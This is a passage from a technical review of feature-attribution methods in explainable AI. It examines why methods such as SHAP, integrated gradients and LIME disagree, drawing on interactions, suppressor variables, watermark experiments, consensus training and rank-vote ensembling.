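In that example, the interaction disappears if we explain the two halves of the data separately, because the model is just x₀ in one half and x₂ in the other. Laberge and colleagues automate this with a decision tree. Each branch splits the data at the column and threshold that leave the model closest to a sum of main effects on either side. They then compute the attributions in each region, using only that region's rows as the reference. In their example, the tree split the data at x₁ = 0.02, and the three methods agreed strongly in both regions.

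Laberge and colleagues tested the approach on six real tables. They trained 60 random forests and boosted-tree models and fitted nine region trees to each, 540 in total. Even trees that split the data at random reduced the disagreement, because predictions within a small region differ less from their average, which shrinks all the scores and the gaps between them. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have been misleading, so they compared their interaction-based trees with random ones and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's predictions. The regression trees produced the smallest scores, but the interaction-based trees reduced disagreement more.

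On a table of hourly bike rentals, permutation importance ranked the working-day column second for one random forest, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. All the region trees for this table split on working days first, because the effect of the hour peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Tracing the disagreement therefore showed that the column matters to the model mainly by changing the effect of the hour.

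Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, add a second cause, dependence between features. Their example is

$$f=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$$

where x₁ and x₄ can take any value, x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1, and x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is 1. For a row with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the main effect of x₁ is 0, because x₂ averages to zero, but its full effect is 3. The feature x₄ has no interactions, yet its score still depends on how a method fills in the absent columns. At x₄ = 1, drawing them from the whole table gives x₄ a score of 2. Drawing only plausible values gives about 2.76, because a high x₄ makes x₃ = 1 more likely. Splitting the data on x₂ removes the disagreement over x₁, and splitting on x₃ removes the disagreement over x₄.

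*GRANITE* builds region trees for disagreement caused by either the method or the model. On the test split of the tabular bike data, these percentages of the original disagreement remained. The ranges cover boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network.

| Source of disagreement | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, single predictions | 26–30 | 10–12 | 3–4 |
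| Interactions, whole table | 36–42 | 12–16 | 3–6 |
| Dependence, single predictions | 36–37 | 15–18 | 11–16 |
| Dependence, whole table | 21–26 | 6–10 | 2–5 |

The pattern is the same for three very different models, which is good evidence that interactions and dependence cause much of the disagreement between these methods. The size of the reduction is harder to judge. The comparison doesn't include random trees, so some of the reduction may come from smaller regions alone. *GRANITE* also allows squared distances, and if these percentages are based on them, a remaining 4 per cent means that a typical gap is still a fifth of its original size.

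Regional explanations also change what the scores explain. In the loan example, if the average applicant is the baseline, IG, Shapley values and ablation all give (0, −8, −2), because every mixture of the two applicants has enough debt for job tenure to count. The methods agree, but they now explain the difference from a similar person. Once the bike table contains only working days, the working-day column is constant and every method gives it a score of zero. A reader who sees only those scores would miss the column that the tree used first.

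The approach suits models with a few sharp changes in behaviour. *GRANITE* notes that smoothly varying effects may need many regions, and each region has its own ranking to read. Its experiments cover only tables.

### Merging features that act together

Alternatively, we can keep all the data together and change the feature units. If we merge debt and years into one feature in the loan example, IG gives it −16 + 4 = −12, Shapley values give it −14 + 2 = −12, and ablation of both columns at once also gives −12. The interaction is now inside the merged feature, so the methods no longer divide it between debt and years.

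Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove a general version of this for groups of columns or patches of pixels. In their framework, interactions between groups cause explanation methods to disagree with each other, and faithfulness metrics to disagree as well. Without such interactions, a single attribution scores best on every metric they consider.

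The dog photograph shows why the metrics also come to agree. With an output of max(*a*, *b*) + 0.6*c*, the two removal tests gave the best score to different rankings. If we merge the ears, *a* and *b*, into one region, it contributes 1 and region *c* contributes 0.6, so both tests give the best score to the ranking that puts the ears first.

According to Papernotes' web summary of the study, the algorithm starts with single columns or small square patches. It finds the group whose scores differ most between a method that ignores interactions with other groups and one that counts them in full. It then merges that group with the one it interacts with most, and repeats. On images it merges only neighbouring patches. On a marketing table, disagreement fell overall as the groups merged. On photographs, the merged patches gave less disagreement than a fixed grid or ordinary super-pixels of the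 same average size across three convolutional networks.

Comparing patches of equal average size is essential, because merging the entire photograph into one patch would guarantee perfect agreement without explaining anything. Grouping also hides the separate effect of each feature. A loan applicant who learns that debt and job tenure together lowered their score by 12 points doesn't learn how much each contributed.

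Regions and groups address the disagreement that remains after the analyst has matched the outputs and chosen methods that all measure contribution. They would not settle the disagreement between saliency and IG on a linear model, because a linear model has no interactions to remove.

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead of the explanation. They penalize disagreement during training, and developers can set how much of it they will accept. Laberge and colleagues report that this penalty tends to make the network more linear, as we would expect from the algebra. If features interact in the real world, for example if job tenure reduces the effect of debt, a developer could gain agreement by training a model that represents that interaction less well.

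### Does stability belong to the model or to the pair?

Elangovan and Ting argue that the stability of explanations depends on the combination of model and attribution method. In their chest X-ray experiment, described earlier, replacing LayerCAM with Grad-CAM++ lowered InceptionV3's stability by 17.3 per cent but changed DenseNet201's by only 1.3 per cent. They call DenseNet201 robust to the choice of method and recommend it over InceptionV3 where explanations are critical.

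Each stability score is the overlap between a network's early and late heatmaps from a single method, so these percentages don't compare the two methods' heatmaps. The two methods could highlight opposite lungs in every X-ray and still give DenseNet201 nearly equal scores, as long as each method's early and late heatmaps were consistent.

We can split the variation among the six overlap scores into the main effects of network and method, and the interaction between them. The choice of network accounts for 82 per cent of the squared variation, the choice of method for 13 per cent, and the interaction for 5 per cent. ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods, but the interaction is large enough to reverse the order of the other two networks.

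The scores for each diagnosis make the reversal look smaller still. Higher numbers mean more stable heatmaps:

| Diagnosis | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
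| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

With both methods, DenseNet201 is more stable than InceptionV3 on normal scans and COVID-19 but less stable on tuberculosis and lung opacity. Which model is more stable depends on the method only for pneumonia.

Elangovan and Ting weight rare diagnoses more heavily, so tuberculosis, with 4 per cent of the test images, accounts for 53 per cent of the overall score. This weighting produces most of InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM, which shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019 if every image counts equally. But the reversal still occurs if every image or every diagnosis counts equally, mainly because InceptionV3 does so badly on COVID-19 with Grad-CAM++.

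Some of the change in the heatmaps may also reflect real changes in the networks. The early copy of InceptionV3 had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.767, compared with 0.935 for the early copy of DenseNet201. InceptionV3 therefore had more left to learn, and a faithful heatmap should change if the network starts to use different evidence. Using only images that every network classified correctly both times doesn't rule this out, because a network can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

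Elangovan and Ting are right that a stability score means little without the name of the attribution method. Their results don't show that the contributions of model and method are inseparable, and their design is too small to measure either one well. They compare three networks and two closely related methods, and describe only one training run per network, so an apparent effect of the architecture could be an accident of that run. Training each network several times and applying both methods to every copy would separate the effects of architecture, training run and method. Adding a method from outside the Grad-CAM family, such as IG, would test whether the network still matters more than the method when the methods differ more.

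## Does agreement between methods show that an attribution is right?

Scientists often trust a conclusion more when several kinds of evidence support it. The usual reason, given in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), is that a faulty assumption behind one line of evidence is unlikely to affect the others if they are independent. *XALIGN* (2026) applies this to attribution. On German Credit, two versions of SHAP and LIME produced similar patterns for loan length and size. The paper takes this as evidence that the explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the relationship is correct. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) goes a little further, cautiously suggesting that agreement can stand in for faithfulness to the model.

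This argument is stronger when the methods' errors are more independent. Suppose two methods each identify the most important of ten columns 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, they agree in 50 per cent of cases, and 98 per cent of those shared answers are right. Now suppose that in half of all cases the second method repeats the first one's answer. They then agree in 75 per cent of cases, but only 79 per cent of the shared answers are right.

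### What the methods share

Attribution methods are far from independent. Saliency, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG) and GradientSHAP all use the network's gradients. IG, DeepLIFT, ablation and Shapley values often share an all-zero baseline, so when zero means black, all four miss a black object. Kernel SHAP and LIME both fit a linear model to altered copies of the input. Every method also explains the same trained model, so if the model has learned something false about the world, all their attributions can reflect it.

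*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) defends the use of agreement under two conditions. The methods must have the same explanatory goal, and users must bear in mind that methods can agree for the wrong reasons. The first condition rules out comparing saliency with IG, because saliency measures sensitivity and IG measures contribution.

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely and colleagues object to judging a method by its agreement with others, because this assumes that there is one ideal explanation. If several rankings are faithful to the model, good methods will disagree and look faulty. They add that existing methods barely correlate with one another on transformers, so there is little reason to expect a new method to correlate with them. Both points show that disagreement doesn't prove an error, but not that agreement is worthless.

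Comparing methods with one another also can't reveal an error they all make. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studies whether attributions favour certain words or positions in a text. It measures a method's own bias by its average distance from the other methods, so a preference shared equally by all of them would count as no bias. A second measure compares attributions pooled over ten trained models with an unbiased reference. It could detect a shared preference, but it can't separate bias in the method from bias in the models.

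### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned or on what stands out in the picture. They trained convolutional networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark in three different ways:

- **Confounded:** 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
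- **Balanced:** half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- **No watermark:** the networks never saw it in training.

The confounded networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat, was 0.92 on confounded test pictures but 0.79 on balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues then explained each network's predictions on two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They used IG, GradientSHAP, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative signals separately. Their score is the relative importance of the watermarked area:

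$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average absolute score in the watermarked area}}{\text{average absolute score over the whole image}}$$

The RIW was around 2 whenever the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, for all five methods and all three kinds of training. If attributions showed what the networks had learned, the RIW should have been highest for the confounded networks. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the RIW that each factor explained on its own.

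| Factor | Deconvolution | IG | GradientSHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the test picture | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 |
| Training, all three kinds | 31 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Training, confounded or balanced only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last row is most relevant to someone looking for shortcuts, because it compares networks for which the watermark was informative with networks for which it wasn't. All five methods marked the watermark as important in both cases. A Laplace filter, which detects edges without using any network, also gave the watermarked area a higher score.

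Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but the methods no longer agreed. The watermark still raised the area's relative importance under LRP-αβ and deconvolution, but now lowered it under LRP-ε and GradientSHAP. IG's score also fell for the confounded and balanced networks, but did not visibly change for those trained without watermarks.

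The likely cause is the baseline. IG and GradientSHAP multiply by the distance from a baseline, which is usually zero, and LRP-ε is the same as gradient × input on a ReLU network. Inverting the values makes zero mean white instead of black. The watermark brightens the picture, so it moves pixels away from zero in the original encoding but towards zero in the inverted one. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ therefore seem to have agreed in the first experiment for different reasons, with LRP-ε following brightness and LRP-αβ following edges.

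In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the share of importance that attribution methods gave to the lightness channel. Four methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. Deconvolution responded to the change only in networks for which brightness had been informative, which is what a user would want, but a majority vote among the methods would have rejected its result.

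Some of the high scores on watermarks may have been right. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on plain pictures, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark affected their outputs. The watermark barely changed the balanced networks' AUROC, which was about 0.89 on all three, but they may still have used its pixels to correct for the brightening. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings.

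### A column that cancels noise

A feature can be useful to a model even if it is unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with two columns. The first is the label plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

| Label | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
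| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Column x₂ has the same values in both classes, so it can't predict the label by itself. But subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise and recovers the label perfectly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, and the methods agree about it. Saliency gives both columns a score of 1. For the first row, gradient × input, IG, DeepLIFT, ablation and Shapley values all give (4, −3) with a zero baseline, because the model is linear. A user would be wrong to conclude from this agreement that x₂ is related to the label.

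The suppressor can even receive the larger score. Wilming and colleagues also analyse a version in which the noise in the two columns is only partly correlated. If the correlation is *c* and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear model weights the columns in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

When the correlation is 0.9 and the first column has twice as much noise, the suppressor's weight is 1.8 times that of the informative column.

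Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. Age then gets a non-zero attribution although it has nothing to do with the disease.

Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because the model gets worse without the suppressor. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output for the second row from 1 to −1, which is the wrong class. Wilming and colleagues show that both pixel flipping and permutation importance assign importance to the suppressor. An attribution can therefore agree with other methods, pass a faithfulness test and still highlight a column that is unrelated to the label.

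One method, Pattern, avoids this by measuring how each column varies with the model's output across the data. In the table, the covariance with the output is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Pattern can do this because it uses the training data as well as the model.

### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) looked for the same effect in images in *XAI-TRIS*. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64-by-64-pixel images, trained three kinds of network to tell the classes apart, and tested 16 attribution methods. The background was white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels outside a shape contain information about the noise inside it and can act as suppressors.

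For any given task and network, most methods performed about equally well, and no method was best overall. They usually did worse with smoothed backgrounds than with white noise. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace edge filter, which doesn't use the network, beat nearly all of them in two of the four tasks. The similar performance shows that many methods can do poorly on the same task, though their heatmaps may differ.

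Two features of the design make these results harder to interpret. The largest drop came in the task where the shapes moved and rotated. The shapes in that task were fainter with smoothed noise, where their weight in the mixture was 0.375, than with white noise, where it was 0.575, and this may explain part of the drop. The edge filter also had an advantage because the smoothed background was much blurrier than the shapes. It would probably do worse on backgrounds with sharp edges.

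In 2025, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended Pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear explanation such as LIME's. It then looks at real examples near the input and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output. Their example has three columns built from two signals and some noise:

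$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, which a model can recover from $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\;s_1,\;s_1-s_2)$. At $s_1=3$ and $s_2=1$, the gradient is (1, 3, 2), so the suppressor x₃ ranks above x₁. PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods and gave less credit to irrelevant pixels. But the exact zero in the example depends on how the columns vary together over the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood that relationship disappears, and the scores move back towards the ordinary gradient. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings on validation images whose correct answer was known, which isn't possible with most real data.

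### Describing the model or the data

Defenders of the usual methods can argue that the scores these methods give a suppressor are correct. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and statistical dependence on the label. In the first row of the two-column table, setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, so a contribution of −3 correctly describes x₂'s influence on the model. It would be a mistake to treat that score as evidence that x₂ and the label are statistically dependent.

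The reply is sound, but it leaves many users without the answer they need. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance or removing the influence of sex from another column. A regulator would need to respond to these two cases in opposite ways, but can't tell which one applies from the attribution for sex alone.

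Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should highlight a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. This rule is too strict for interactions when it is applied to one column at a time. In the PatternLocal example, neither x₁ nor x₂ is associated with the label on its own, even though the label depends on the signals they carry. *XAI-TRIS* avoids the problem by also counting features that the experimenters made relevant.

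Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5 per cent did this. They then tested the practice on simulated tables with known relationships. High model accuracy was necessary for correct explanations but didn't guarantee them.

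Wang and colleagues also found evidence that a feature ranking is more likely to be right when one method gives similar rankings for different models. They trained several equally accurate models on each table and compared the method's rankings across them. Agreement between these rankings correlated strongly with how well they matched the true ones, at 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. It correlated less with whether the explanations had the direction of each effect right, at 0.33 and 0.22. Agreement between the models' predictions gave almost no information about the rankings.

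Changing the model, unlike changing the method, tests whether the data support only one way of making the prediction. But it wouldn't expose a suppressor that all the compared models rely on. In the two-column example, any linear model that predicts the label perfectly has to use x₂.

### Training a model until its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues add their penalty for disagreement between methods to the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. With the signs set so that agreement lowers the loss, the total amounts to

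$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big(1-\mu\,s-(1-\mu)\,p\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction errors, *s* is the rank correlation between two attributions, and *p* is their Pearson correlation. λ sets the weight on agreement, and μ divides the penalty between the two correlations.

The experiments used three tables with six or seven columns, and the penalty compared the gradient with IG. On California Housing, the share of column pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent on unseen data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56 to 79 per cent, although neither was part of the penalty. On the electricity table, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three tables.

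Schwarzschild and colleagues added random columns to the data to check whether the penalty had made the attributions meaningless. With the penalty, the share of LIME explanations with a random column in the top five fell from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent on the electricity table. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing table, it fell from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The penalty evidently didn't produce agreement by making the scores arbitrary.

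It did make the networks more linear, but that can't fully explain why agreement improved. A standard technique that keeps weights small also made networks more linear, yet hardly improved agreement. The reason may be that the gradient and IG can rank features differently even on a linear model. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 1), the gradient is (3, 1) and IG gives (0.3, 1), so they disagree about which feature comes first. If the first weight rises to 20, IG gives (2, 1) and both methods rank x₁ first. Agreement can therefore rise because a network relies more heavily on a few columns.

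Consensus training may be useful if a company wants a model whose explanations don't depend much on the choice of attribution method. But agreement in such a model is weak evidence that the attributions are right, because the training directly rewarded agreement.

### Putting attributions to a vote

Another option is to keep the model and combine several attributions into one. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented in April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues tried simple averaging and four voting rules for combining ten methods' rankings of image patches. One of the rules, the Borda count, gives each patch points for its place in each ranking and adds them up.

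The voting rules rest on two assumptions, that the rankings are independent and that they scatter around a correct ranking $\pi^*$ in a particular way:

$$P(\pi\mid\pi^*)\propto e^{-\gamma\,d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

Here *d* is the distance between two rankings, and γ sets how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Xu and colleagues combined all ten methods by vote, then repeated the vote with only the top-ranked methods, chosen so that their distances fitted this pattern. The table shows results for ResNet-18 when the highest-ranked patches are masked, and lower numbers are better.

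| Combination | ImageNet, all ten | ImageNet, selected | Skin images, all ten | Skin images, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The best single method scored 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.52 on the skin images. On ImageNet, every vote among all ten methods did worse than the best single method, while every vote among the selected methods did better. The advantage doesn't hold on every measure. On a related measure, based on how often masking changes the predicted class, the best single method scored 0.34 on ImageNet and the best combination only 0.37.

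The selection step could explain much of the improvement, since removing weak methods should help under almost any voting rule. It also can't confirm that the votes centre on the correct ranking, which is unknown. Xu and colleagues instead measured each method's distance from the combined ranking, and methods that share an error can pass this test because they agree on a wrong ranking.

Xu and colleagues report that a lack of independence made little difference. In their test, training models on separate parts of the data gave much the same results as training them all on the same data. But the attribution methods still shared their gradients and baselines. Eight of the ten use a backward pass through the network, and the other two, occlusion and feature ablation, both remove parts of the image. If each method gets an equal vote, the backward-pass methods therefore have 80 per cent of the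 votes.

Weighting the votes by quality could correct this imbalance. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) weight them using measures of complexity, faithfulness and stability in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*. The result depends on those measures, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

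Averaging can also hide a conflict. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scales attributions from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network to the same overall size, then averages them. It presents the lower scores this gives to features with strongly conflicting signs as an advantage. But if a column's three attributions are 0.6, −0.6 and 0, its average is 0, the same as for a column that no model uses. Reporting the spread alongside the average would distinguish the two cases.

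Collecting more attributions doesn't necessarily help either. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down what a model might predict elsewhere. Neither gradients nor SHAP values do this if the model can be arbitrarily complex. For gradients, the proof changes the function in a tiny region around the input, which can produce any gradient there without changing the predictions at any finite set of other points.

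This result still holds for any finite number of explanations but, like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, it depends on how complex the model is allowed to be. SHAP values become informative if the model is a decision tree of limited depth, and gradients if the model's slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly.
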